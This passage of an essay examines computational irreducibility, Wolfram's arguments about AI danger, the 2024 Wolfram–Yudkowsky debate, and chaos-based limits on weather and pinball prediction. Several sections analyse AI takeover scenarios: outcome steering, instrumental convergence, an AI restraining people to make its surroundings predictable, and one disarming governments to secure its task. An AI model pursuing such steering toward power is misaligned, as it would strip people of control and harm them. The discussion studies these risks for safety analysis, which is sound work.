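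| Systems that are not obviously simple are computationally equivalent | Conjecture |

Irreducibility also limits how many steps a predictor can skip, but not how fast it can take them. Astronomers calculate the paths of the planets step by step, yet they can predict positions centuries ahead because a computer takes each step much faster than the planets do. In a question session in May 2026, however, Wolfram said that for some physical systems we know the underlying laws, but following every step on a computer is "hopelessly inefficient" compared with letting real molecules do it. A fast enough machine could therefore predict some irreducible processes, though probably not those that involve huge numbers of interacting parts.

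### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram holds that every irreducible process contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility, features that can be predicted by a shortcut even though the process as a whole cannot. In a question session in March 2026, he described finding such pockets as a key part of what science does.

Rule 30 has some regularity at its right edge. Let *j* be a cell's distance inward from the edge, starting at 0. From one row to the next, the cell at distance *j* changes color if at least one of the cells at distances *j* − 1 and *j* − 2 was black, and otherwise keeps its color. The outermost cell has only white cells beyond it, so it is always black. The next cell therefore changes color in every row. Suppose that the cells at distances *j* − 1 and *j* − 2 both repeat every *p* rows. After *p* rows, the cell at distance *j* has changed color either an even number of times,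 and is back to its original color, or an odd number of times, and needs another *p* rows to return to it. The cell therefore repeats every *p* or 2*p* rows.

The argument doesn't depend on the interior of the pattern, so a mathematician can study the edge alone. Rowland (2006) did so in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* for the outermost 121 diagonals that are not entirely white, up to row 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion). The whole pattern up to that row has about 10^24 cells, roughly nine billion times as many as those diagonals contain.

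The edge has infinitely many pockets of reducibility, because the cells at every fixed distance from it eventually repeat, but these pockets don't answer Wolfram's questions about the center column. The center cell of row *t* is at distance *t* from the edge, so the column moves one cell further away with each row and never stays at a distance where the pattern has begun to repeat. A system can have infinitely many predictable features, and the feature we care about may still not be one of them.

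### Simplified versions of the 256 rules

People seldom need every detail. Somebody who wants to know when a kettle will boil has no use for the path of each molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, checked whether Wolfram's rules also become easier to predict when some of the detail is left out. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with a single cell, which throws away information. They then looked for a simplified rule that always made two routes agree:

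run the original rule for *N* steps, then simplify = simplify, then run the simplified rule for one step.

A simplification had to agree exactly with the original rule for every possible starting row. When one does, anyone who needs only the simplified picture can ignore the original rule.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The simplified row follows rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbors were black. A solid black band therefore loses one block at each end every three steps. A band of nine blocks shrinks to seven, five, three and one, and is gone after 15 steps, regardless of the finer pattern.

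Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplifications for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of each made by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. They did not know whether these rules cannot be simplified or whether a bigger search would have succeeded.

The count of 240 includes many rules that were simple to begin with, and some of the simplifications are useless. For rule 110, one simplification marks a block of five cells as 1 if it is 01010 and as 0 otherwise. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so the simplified row is all zeros after the first step. This prediction about an irreducible process is correct but gives almost no information. Other simplifications of rule 110 kept most of the detail. With blocks of 11 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could reduce the 2,048 possible blocks by only 463.

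The longer paper argues that a simplified description becomes almost certain to exist as the blocks get larger. This weakens the hope that irreducibility will prevent a powerful machine from making useful predictions, but the machine could not choose which features would be predictable. For instance, it might foresee that a rumor would start a run on a bank, but not which customer would arrive first. How much irreducibility protects people depends on which kind of knowledge a harmful plan would need.

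### What Wolfram concludes about AI

In his 2023 essay, published a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Wolfram argues that no set of rules could guarantee that an AI never does anything bad, even if we could define "bad", once the behavior of the AI or its surroundings is irreducible. Tests cannot guarantee it either, because they cover only the cases somebody thought to try. The only systematic way to avoid surprises is to keep the system reducible, but then it "can't make use of the full power of computation".

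Wolfram thinks people will nonetheless need something like a constitution for AIs, but expects that it too would have consequences no one could foresee. Courts and legislatures patch human laws when a new situation comes up, but if AIs ran everything automatically by their constitution, there would be no room for such patches.

In Wolfram's view, his warning applied only weakly to ChatGPT. Data in such a network "ripples once through the system", so the computation is shallow and cannot be irreducible on its own. But ChatGPT also reads back the text it has written, and this loop could in principle support any computation. Later models that reason at length in writing before they answer use the loop much more, so his warning applies more strongly to them.

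Wolfram expects an AI-run world to be like the weather, in that people will be able to describe events only roughly and will sometimes fail to see them coming. He imagines an AI counterpart of a hurricane or an ice age. People have had billions of years of evolution to adapt to nature's regularities, but they are starting from scratch with AIs. He thinks all they can really do is build their civilization so that such events "don't fundamentally matter" to it. That would be difficult, because his essay also has AIs running much of the infrastructure.

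In the section "So Will It End Badly?", Wolfram asks whether AIs might wipe people out. He notes that nature could do that too, but apart from accidents such as a strike from space, it seems to be in enough of an equilibrium that nothing too dramatic will happen. AIs are new and may be different. He then considers whether AIs could improve themselves until a single "apex intelligence" dominates everything else. He argues that irreducibility prevents this, because no computational system can be the best at everything. Whatever achievement we specify, some other program will exceed it. For any limit on running time, for example, there is a program that runs longer and then stops. He concludes that there will be an ecosystem of AIs with no single winner.

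The mathematics is right, but it doesn't support the conclusion. A billion is larger than seven even though there is no largest whole number. Similarly, a machine could be far ahead of every person and every other existing machine even though better programs are possible, because a program that nobody has found or run can't compete with it. The argument for danger doesn't require a program that beats every possible rival, just as it doesn't require Hoel's superorganism. Nor would an ecosystem necessarily be safe for us, since most species have gone extinct even though no single species has ever won the competition.

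Wolfram concedes part of this himself, writing that the ecosystem may be the final outcome but not what happens in the shorter term. He sees "a certain danger" in the present tendency to centralize AI, because a few large systems would lack the stabilizing influence of many others. He also worries that AIs may pick up from people a drive to win, perhaps even against people, and hopes a constitution could help prevent this.

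### A limit on machines and on their makers

Computational irreducibility limits what an AI can foresee, which makes it harder for the AI to plan a takeover far in advance. It equally limits what the AI's developers can foresee about its behavior. Anyone reassured by the first limit must also accept the second, which implies that nobody can prove in general that a powerful AI is safe.

The second limit probably matters more. A guarantee is a claim about every case, so a single overlooked exception makes it false. A machine seeking power could rely on plans that usually work and correct them along the way. The balance would be different if a failed attempt would alert people and leave the machine no second chance, because a plan that has to work the first time needs much more foresight.

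In July 2026 Wolfram, in *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, showed how well an exception can hide. He studied Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write digits on a tape, with only a few internal states each. One with three states seems to add 1 to any number, until it turns 7 into 9. Another is correct up to 14 and then turns 15 into 20. A machine with four states passes every test up to 62 and turns 63 into 72. For machines with *s* states, the latest first error came at

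2^(2(*s* − 1)) − 1,

which is 3, 15 and 63 for two, three and four states. Wolfram found this pattern for those three sizes only. If it continued, a machine with 20 states could pass about 275 billion tests in a row and fail the next one. Such surprises are common in his experience. After 40 years of studying simple rules, Wolfram, in *What Is Ruliology?*, wrote in January 2026, he still finds ones that seem to behave in only one way and eventually do something completely different.

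The essay on bugs also shows that guarantees are sometimes possible, even for a system whose behavior is unpredictable in detail. More than nine million of the four-state machines add 1 correctly every time. For some smaller machines, Wolfram had a computer prove this for all numbers by mathematical induction, showing that the first case holds and that each case implies the next. He also examined a cellular automaton that is meant to double the length of any block of cells. Its patterns look wild, but he could show that it never fails, because the edge of the pattern never moves outward and keeps moving into the interior until the pattern settles.

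We can know some things about how a program will behave without foreseeing everything it will do, which weakens the choice Wolfram offers between power and predictability. He asks what the point of running a program would be if we could completely foresee what it will do. We can know that a sorting program will always put a list in order, but we still need to run it to find out which name comes first. Similarly, engineers who want a safe AI need to foresee only that it will stay within certain bounds. The hard part is to state those bounds precisely for something as vague as harm, and then to design a system simple enough in that one respect for a proof to exist.

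Wolfram doubts that such proofs will go far. In the May 2026 session, he said he suspected "quite a cliff" between what people can verify and what they have no hope of verifying. He noted that chip designers prove useful facts about small parts of a processor, but nobody has seriously verified the core operations of any realistic cryptocurrency. He was not convinced that AI would change this. His impression was that language models find bugs mainly by recognizing the kinds of mistakes people make, and less by following complicated logic to unusual cases.

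### Wolfram on AI since 2023

The 2023 essay is still Wolfram's fullest written statement on the danger. The 2026 ebook edition of *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* has the same section headings, and its afterword shares its title with the essay's closing part, on the history of jobs and how Americans spend their time. His thinking has developed more in other essays, in his question sessions, and in a long 2024 debate with Yudkowsky.

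Wolfram's most important addition, *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (May 2025), asks what a mind with far more than our 100 billion neurons could do. He insists that no brain can overcome irreducibility. But brains get by in an irreducible world by using its pockets of reducibility, and a bigger brain could hold more of them in mind at once. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words each, and he suggests that a bigger brain might handle millions, which could give it "a more precise model of the world". He also notes that artificial networks seem to have passed a series of thresholds in ability as they grew.

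Accepting this means accepting much of what the warning about superintelligence requires. People and a much larger mind would face the same ultimate limit, but the larger mind could predict more before reaching it. Chimpanzees and people also live in the same irreducible world, yet people have found far more of its regularities and used them to decide what happens to chimpanzees. Irreducibility limits foresight, but it gives no reason to think humans are near that limit.

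Wolfram has been skeptical about how fast AI is advancing. In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), he compared AI to a wild animal that people have to harness. He said people had predicted that the animal would get much stronger and smarter, but "There's not a lot of evidence for that." He regarded advances such as step-by-step reasoning as incremental engineering. This was a poor reading of the evidence even then, since METR's time horizons were growing fast for most of 2025. In March 2026 Wolfram still held that the core technology had not changed much, though better harnesses were letting his company use AI for more and more of its work.

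Wolfram said in May 2026 that much of the "doom thinking" about AI was exactly the same in the 1960s and had now come back. He is right about its age, since Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine appeared in 1965. But nobody then had any idea how to build such a machine, and Wolfram himself added that the technology may now be "much more real".

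## The 2024 debate between Wolfram and Yudkowsky

Six months before Wolfram published his essay on bigger brains, he spent more than four hours discussing AI with Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent machines to kill everyone unless people stop building them. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released the conversation on 11 November 2024. According to the episode notes, MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI could develop goals that differ from ours, and Wolfram questioned whether AI would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears.

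Yudkowsky objects to the phrase "AI risk". He says nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth, according to his institute, MIRI (2025). Kelly had used asteroids to argue the opposite, that a remote danger should not guide policy.

### Irreducibility and the "index of smart"

Wolfram and Yudkowsky were discussing irreducibility as a limit on intelligence within seven minutes. The two podcast chapters with irreducibility in their titles total less than 17 minutes, but Wolfram kept returning to the idea, according to *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a listener's post on the blog New Savanna.

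In the first hour Wolfram also rejected a single scale of intelligence. *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an AI-generated transcript in which he says he has "never really believed in" *g*, the general factor in human test scores. He offered himself as an example, saying he is pretty smart at some things and "pretty dumb" at others. This is poor evidence against *g*, which is compatible with one person having very uneven abilities. The post also notes that Wolfram accepts that one person can predict better than another, or beat them, in a particular case.

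The New Savanna listener reports that Wolfram also said he has long been used to computers smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter too. Whether a smarter machine is dangerous depends on its goals, a question the two men took a long time to reach. The universe has no known goals involving Wolfram, and a computer that beats him at algebra stops when it has the answer, so his being used to them may not be a reason to be calm about a machine with other goals.

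About 20 minutes in, they began discussing human extinction, and they spent most of the next hour on consciousness, ethics and truth. Yudkowsky said the universe gets a little darker whenever somebody is shot or dies of old age. Wolfram replied, "Viscerally, I agree with you. Scientifically, I have a bit of a hard time." He thought there was no abstract way to establish what ought to happen. Some people took him to mean that human extinction would be fine. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, corrected them by quoting Wolfram's statement that preserving the kinds of things humans do is good.

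The correction is fair, and Wolfram and Yudkowsky spent more time on the dispute about ethics than it deserved. A commenter on *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms* observed that public policy takes people's preferences as given. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will fall without first proving that a collapse would be objectively bad.

### Whether a machine can want something

After an hour and a half, Wolfram and Yudkowsky turned to motivation. Wolfram was stuck at first on what "wanting" is and whether the word just projects human feelings onto machines, according to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, another LessWrong post. By one account, he asked whether water wants to fall.

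We can say that a system wants an outcome, in a thin sense that applies whether or not it has feelings, when it reaches that outcome from many starting points and finds new routes around obstacles, including routes that first lead away from the outcome. A chess program will give up its queen if that leads to checkmate, and if its opponent blocks one route to a win, it looks for another. A stream runs around a rock, but it doesn't want to reach lower ground in this sense, because it never climbs a ridge to reach a lower valley on the other side.

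In the podcast, Wolfram and Yudkowsky spend more than 21 minutes on explanations by purpose and explanations by mechanism. Both kinds of explanation can be true of a chess program. A complete record of the computer's electrical states would explain every move, but someone who wanted to predict the result would do much better to assume that the program is trying to win.

Language models start out by learning to predict text, and according to one listener's live notes, Yudkowsky argued that such a system could end up with goals that go beyond prediction. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* recalls Yudkowsky's earlier debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. It interprets Ngo as believing that people could safely act on an AI's predictions because the AI itself would do nothing. It argues that if people do whatever an AI tells them, the result is much the same as if the AI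 had acted itself, so having humans carry out the actions doesn't by itself add safety. This argument applies when the AI chooses its advice for the effect the advice will have. It doesn't apply to a tide table, because the figures don't depend on what sailors do after reading them.

By the end of this stretch, the post says, Wolfram had moved from wanting to the more abstract idea of steering toward goals.

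### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Steering may need much less foresight than Wolfram's objection assumes. Yudkowsky had made the basic argument in two blog posts in October 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose he plays chess against somebody far better than he is. If he could predict each of his opponent's moves, he could play equally well by choosing the move he predicts the opponent would make in his position. He can't, so the moves will surprise him, but he can still be confident that he will lose. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport in a strange city can't predict each turn but can still expect to arrive there.

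The difference in confidence can be enormous. Say that an observer guesses each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time. The chance of guessing all of them in a 40-move game is

(1/2)^40,

or about one in a trillion. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91,

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. An observer who knows only the two ratings can therefore predict the result fairly well and the game not at all.

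This argument is about an observer who can't predict the agent, while Wolfram's objection is about an agent that can't predict the world. The 2008 examples answer his objection only in part, because the agents in them can predict some of what will happen. The friend who drives to the airport knows the way, and the chess champion looks further ahead than the loser.

Chess still offers some support for the second claim. No player can calculate from the opening to checkmate. Strong players look some moves ahead and choose positions that tend to turn out well, such as those with more pieces and a safer king. In Wolfram's terms, these features are pockets of reducibility, and relying on them is enough to win.

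In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, the podcast host Liron Shapira makes "outcome steering" the core of his case for danger. By this he means working backward from a desired outcome to the actions that would bring it about. He grants that for decades chess programs beat people at chess but were useless in the physical world, which offers far too many possible moves. He expects people to lose their advantage there, since nothing suggests that a brain running on 20 watts is the best possible steering device. One of his listeners replied that people dominate tigers through thousands of years of cooperation, and that a naked man in a tiger's cage steers very little. This is a good reply to the comparison with tigers, but many copies of an AI could cooperate too.

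### Steering rule 30

In rule 30, Wolfram's favorite example, changing the color of a cell's left neighbor always changes the color the cell will have in the next row. Suppose someone may change the cell just left of the center column in each row. Before each step, she reads the center cell and its two neighbors, works out the next center cell, and changes the left neighbor if she wants the other color. She can make the center column follow any sequence of black and white this way. She never has to look more than one row ahead, even though nobody knows a shortcut for predicting the column when it is left alone.

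Suppose she wants the center column to be black in every row. Starting from one black cell, the rows look like this after her changes:

| Row | Rule 30 left alone | Rule 30 steered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 11 |
| 2 | 11001 | 101 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1011 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 10101 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 101011 |
| 6 | 1100100001001 | 1010101 |

The center column is the first digit of each steered row. Everything to its left stays white, and everything to its right settles into stripes. Her interference removed the complicated pattern, so she didn't have to predict it.

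If irreducibility keeps an agent from predicting its surroundings, the agent may have a reason to make them simpler. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* suggests that anything pursuing a goal hard enough might want to put "all of the atoms on the most predictable path it can dictate". People are a large source of unpredictability, so irreducibility might give a powerful machine a motive to restrain us as well as making it harder to do so. This is speculative, but I can't see that Wolfram's argument rules it out.

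The steering was easy because the cell she could change was next to the center column. Irreducibility matters more when feedback is slower. Suppose she may change only the cell 100 places to the left of the center. A change there takes 100 rows to reach the center column, so she has to work out in advance whether she will want it, and that requires calculating 100², or 10,000, cells before her first decision. If she had to choose the whole starting row and then leave it alone, controlling the first million rows would take about a trillion cell calculations by any known method, compared with reading three million cells if she could change the cell next to the column as she went.

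### When steering fails

She also saw every cell perfectly, which no agent in the physical world can do. Suppose that small errors double at every step, that an agent can measure the state of a system to within δ, and that it can tolerate an error of ε. After *k* steps without a correction the error may be as large as 2^*k* × δ, so the agent has to correct at least once every

log₂(ε/δ)

steps. If it measures to within a thousandth of the system's full range and can tolerate a tenth, it must act at least every six steps. After ten steps without a correction, the error could cover the whole range. The system is equally unpredictable in the long run either way, and the agent keeps control only if it corrects errors faster than they grow.

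Some plans need little correction because they work in most futures. A farmer who can't forecast next year's harvest can store grain. Money, allies and spare copies of oneself are similarly useful, which is the instrumental convergence thesis again. Unpredictability makes such general-purpose resources more valuable.

Steering by feedback works badly when an action can't be undone, when its effects take a long time to show, or when someone is working against it. A takeover could involve all three. People also steer by feedback, and they can correct a machine they can't predict if they notice the problem in time and can still change the machine. Shapira thinks superintelligence would break this cycle of building, failing and fixing. If he is right, the advantage goes to whichever side corrects its mistakes faster. A machine that thinks faster than people would have an advantage in anything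 done by computer, but a smaller one where it had to wait for a factory to be built or an experiment to finish.

### Unintended goals and mollusk shells

In the third hour, the debate turned to whether anyone can make an unpredictable system safe, and then to where an AI's goals would come from. The commenter on thezvi, who had followed both men's work for years, thought they agreed on a good deal. Training rewards a system for meeting an objective, and the system meets it through internal rules of thumb and subgoals that people didn't choose and can't understand. Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility supports this half of Yudkowsky's case.

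According to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, Wolfram considered how small accidental quirks in training could later produce unwanted behavior, and concluded that an AI would probably have at least one subgoal that nobody intended. He then asked whether an arbitrary goal is lethal on average. According to the post, his intuition was that filling the space of possible goals would be like filling the space of possible mollusk shells, where each shell ends up with some role in its environment.

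The comparison comes from Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002), where he argued that real shells come in nearly all the shapes that a simple growth rule can produce. In his view, most of these shapes are good enough, so evolution did not have to pick out a few. If goals are like shell shapes, most strange goals would be harmless.

But a snail with an odd shell doesn't need the rest of the beach, so nothing about shells corresponds to instrumental convergence. The average is also the wrong thing to ask about if one lethal goal is enough. Suppose that 1% of arbitrary goals are lethal and that 100 powerful AIs each have one arbitrary goal, chosen independently. The chance that at least one of the goals is lethal is

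1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the other 99 AIs would stop the dangerous one. Wolfram could raise this objection, which would fit his picture of an ecosystem with no single winner.

The post's author, who expects AI to kill us, was also unsure why nearly any goal should lead to extremes. The discussion turned to an AI asked to make a copy of a strawberry that is accurate down to its cells. A commenter argued that this would take decades of new technology, so to be sure of succeeding, the AI would have to prevent nuclear war from interrupting the work. The author thought disabling the weapons would be easier than taking over the world. The commenter replied that governments would repair them or build more, and that the power to prevent this reliably amounts to the power to take over.

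The argument works for an AI that wants near certainty and will pursue one task for decades. An AI that is content with a 90% chance of success, or that gives up after a week, has no such reason to disarm anyone. So the argument depends on how much certainty trained systems seek and how long they persist, which the strawberry example takes for granted.

The commenter on thezvi thought the real disagreement was about whether an AI's unintended subgoals would be directed at anything. On the commenter's reading, Wolfram sees these subgoals as similar to his cellular automata. They may behave in very complicated ways, but there is no reason to think they are directed at anything, and direction is what makes a goal dangerous. The commenter thought that Wolfram had not explained this clearly, that Yudkowsky had missed it, and that the two men reached it only in the last minutes of the debate.

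This is Wolfram's best point in the debate, stronger than his argument about shells. A stray process inside an AI is only a bug if it computes something useless, but it works against people if it steers events toward an unintended goal. One reply is that an AI that learns to complete long tasks has to recover from setbacks and find new routes, so its training rewards steering in general, and an unintended goal could use the same skill. This reply seems persuasive for AI agents that work for hours on their own, but much less so for a program that only sorts photographs.

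### How listeners judged it

Many listeners found the conversation exasperating. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* is a post by a listener who was "incredibly frustrated" for the first hour, as Wolfram raised questions that Yudkowsky had written about at length in 2008. A commenter on the post remembered Yudkowsky complaining toward the end that he was reporting a forest fire and Wolfram wanted to define fire. The same commenter suspected that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on irreducibility.

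Others defended Wolfram. The post's author found him more interesting than Ngo because he had traced where bizarre goals might come from. The New Savanna listener had expected the two to talk past each other, but thought they had found common ground by the fourth hour. Yudkowsky called it a fine conversation, but said he would like another with a scientist who takes for granted that the possible death of everyone is a big deal.

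The complaint about definitions is partly right. According to the account on thezvi, Wolfram asked what makes one technology better than another. That question delayed the argument without changing it, but asking what it means for a machine to want something led to the main disagreement. The LessWrong post says that near the end, Wolfram told Yudkowsky to firm up his rough calculations because they had different intuitions. This was reasonable, since neither man could say what share of possible goals would be lethal.

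One commenter on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* was impressed enough to forecast how Wolfram's position might change. Wolfram had said he couldn't process much of the discussion in real time, and the commenter expected him to keep thinking about it and perhaps dislike where it led. The commenter gave a 20% chance that within 18 months Wolfram would publicly oppose letting ambitious frontier AI research continue, a 6% chance that he would become more optimistic, and a 74% chance that he would stay silent or keep asking open-minded questions. The commenter also gave an 88% chance that Wolfram would side with the pessimists if he were forced to take sides after plenty of thought.

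The 18 months ended in May 2026. That month, Wolfram described much of the "doom thinking" about AI as a return of ideas from the 1960s. In October 2025, he had seen little evidence that AI was becoming much stronger. Neither remark is a call to stop research, and both sound somewhat calmer than the open-minded questioning that the commenter thought most likely. An event with a 20% chance should fail to happen four times out of five, so this outcome is only weak evidence of how well the commenter understood him.

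## Weather forecasting as a test of limits on prediction

Wolfram expects a world run by AIs to resemble the weather, which people can predict only roughly. Weather is also the best-documented case of a limit on prediction. For decades, forecasters have checked their forecasts against the actual weather. They also have a theory of how far ahead anyone could predict it, and AI models have recently begun to outperform them. The forecasters' record gives some idea of how close people had come to the limit without AI.

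### Lorenz and the growth of errors

In 1961, Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to repeat part of a run of a simple computer model of the weather. He typed in numbers from a printout, which gave three decimal places where the computer had kept six, so 0.506127 became 0.506. The new run followed the old one at first, then diverged until the two had nothing in common, even though the model had no randomness in it. A system is chaotic when small differences in its starting state grow exponentially in this way.

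Wolfram's irreducibility is about the work needed to compute an outcome from a known starting state. Chaos limits prediction even with unlimited computing power, because nobody can measure the starting state exactly.

The formula for how often an agent has to correct its steering also gives the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast stays useful. With a starting error *e*, a largest tolerable error *E* and a doubling time *τ*, the horizon is

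*T* = *τ* × log₂(*E*/*e*).

Suppose errors double every 1.5 days. Cutting the starting error to a tenth adds 1.5 × log₂ 10, or about 5 days, however good the forecast was before. If forecasts now run out after 10 days, better measurement would extend them as follows:

| Starting error | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Today's | 10 days |
| One tenth of today's | 15 days |
| One hundredth | 20 days |
| One thousandth | 25 days |
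| One millionth | 40 days |

Measurements a million times as good would make the horizon only four times as long.

Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to larger scales. If so, each improvement in measurement would extend forecasts by less than the one before. For example, if the first tenfold cut in measurement error added 5 days, and each later cut added half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed 10 days. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, in which errors grow at the same rate however small they are.

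The familiar two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. Later work has changed it only modestly. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that a tenfold cut in starting errors would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other detailed simulations, the limit was 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

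### What AI has done within the limit

Conventional forecasting programs solve the equations of physics on a grid. Most AI weather models instead learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. They predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, then repeat that step to forecast further ahead.

Lorenz and others had doubted that forecasting from data alone could work. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite one estimate that it would take 10^30 years of records. That estimate applies only to the method of searching the records for a near-copy of today's weather and using what came next as the forecast. A neural network learns patterns that apply across situations and even regions, so 40 years of records were enough for it to rival the physics-based models.

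AI's contribution to weather forecasting is clearest for hurricanes. Google DeepMind published its hurricane model in *Nature* in August 2026. On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. This could give up to an extra day of warning, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). If errors in a storm's predicted path doubled every 1.5 days, gaining that day through better measurement alone would require cutting the starting error by 37%.

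The model has also predicted storms' paths more accurately than professional forecasters. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compared it with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center up to 6 September 2026. Its path errors were smaller by up to 30% at five days, and it roughly matched the center on storms' strength. At the same doubling rate, a 30% smaller error corresponds to about 18 hours of extra lead time. The official forecasts were hard to beat because the center's staff had been using the model's output since 2025.

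That record covers part of one season, before the first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, in October. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models initially predicted Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore in the Panhandle, near Destin. A single storm is weak evidence, but this result is consistent with the longer record.

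Better measurement can still improve forecasts. Earlier AI models started from the same kind of processed estimate of the atmosphere that physics-based models use, so their gains came mostly from using existing information better. *WeatherNext 3*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a newer model that also uses the latest satellite observations and can start a new forecast every hour.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that AI weather models do so well because they learn from data that lacks fine detail. They tested this on a small system that Lorenz invented in 1996, with 8 slow variables standing for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale weather. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than networks trained on the full data. The first group had learned the average effect of the fast variables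 without picking up their rapid errors. Leaving out detail made the rest easier to predict, as it did in Israeli and Goldenfeld's simplified cellular automata.

The effect also appeared in Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves one hour at a time gave them for only 2. Coarser data may not fully explain the difference, since the hourly version has to run 24 times as often and has more chances to add errors.

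### Attempts to test the two-week limit

AI models run fast enough for experiments that used to be impractical. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, to test whether any starting state would have led to a good forecast weeks later. They ran it from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. After each run they compared the forecast with what had happened, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted those numbers slightly. They repeated this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones.

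The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the procedure to 32 days. The resulting forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days, about twice the supposed limit, and were statistically better than unadjusted ones up to day 33. The adjustments were no bigger than the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere.

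Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather that followed. Chaos also makes such a starting state easier to find, because a tiny change today can have a large effect on day 20. Someone who already knows the weather on day 20 can look for a change that leads to it, whether or not that change corrects a real error. Vonich and Hakim replied that the average change made physical sense, since it strengthened a tropical circulation known to be too weak in the original data. But when they gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the improvement was evidently specific to GraphCast.

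*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), published in November, left the starting state alone and adjusted the model. Changing about 0.25% as many numbers as GraphCast contains cut the ten-day error by 86%, the same reduction as adjusting the starting state had produced. This further weakened Vonich and Hakim's own case, because a better fit does not show whether the starting state or the model was at fault.

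Vonich and Hakim also used Pangu-Weather as a check, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's gain from the new starting states shrank from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%, so some of the correction carries over between models. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer limit on predicting the atmosphere, and they do not know where real correction ends and overfitting (matching the accidents of one case) begins.

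Another objection is that AI weather models lack the kind of error growth that is supposed to set the limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that tiny errors in these models grow at a steady exponential rate, without the initial burst seen in physics-based models. They also trained an AI model to infer past weather from present weather, and its results were useful up to 6.5 days back, although the same exercise with the equations of physics fails almost at once. A long forecast horizon in such a model might therefore be weak evidence about the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim had argued in reply that their forecasts tracked the real atmosphere, not a simulation of it, so perhaps small-scale errors affect large-scale weather less than Lorenz thought. Their later doubts about overfitting weaken that argument, and the two-week limit has been neither confirmed nor overturned.

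### Pinball and the low ceiling

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has used chaos to argue that some abilities have a ceiling no intelligence can pass. The group's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through an example in which a ball bounces among three round disks arranged in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimeters, and the gap *L* between disks is 5 centimeters.

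Suppose the ball's path is uncertain by a small distance *db* and it strikes a disk at an angle *θ* from head-on. Because the disk is curved, the uncertainty in that angle is *dθ* = *db*/(*R* cos *θ*). The bounce doubles it, so by the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk its position is uncertain by at least

2*L* × *dθ* = 2*L* × *db*/(*R* cos *θ*) ≥ (2*L*/*R*) × *db* = 5 *db*.

Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. An initial error the width of an atom, 10^−10 meters, grows after 12 bounces to

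5^12 × 10^−10 ≈ 0.024 meters,

or 2.4 centimeters, which is more than the radius of a disk. Quantum mechanics rules out doing much better, so nobody can predict the ball beyond about 12 bounces. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter would lose track of it after three or four. Aiming a million times more precisely therefore gains only eight or nine bounces.

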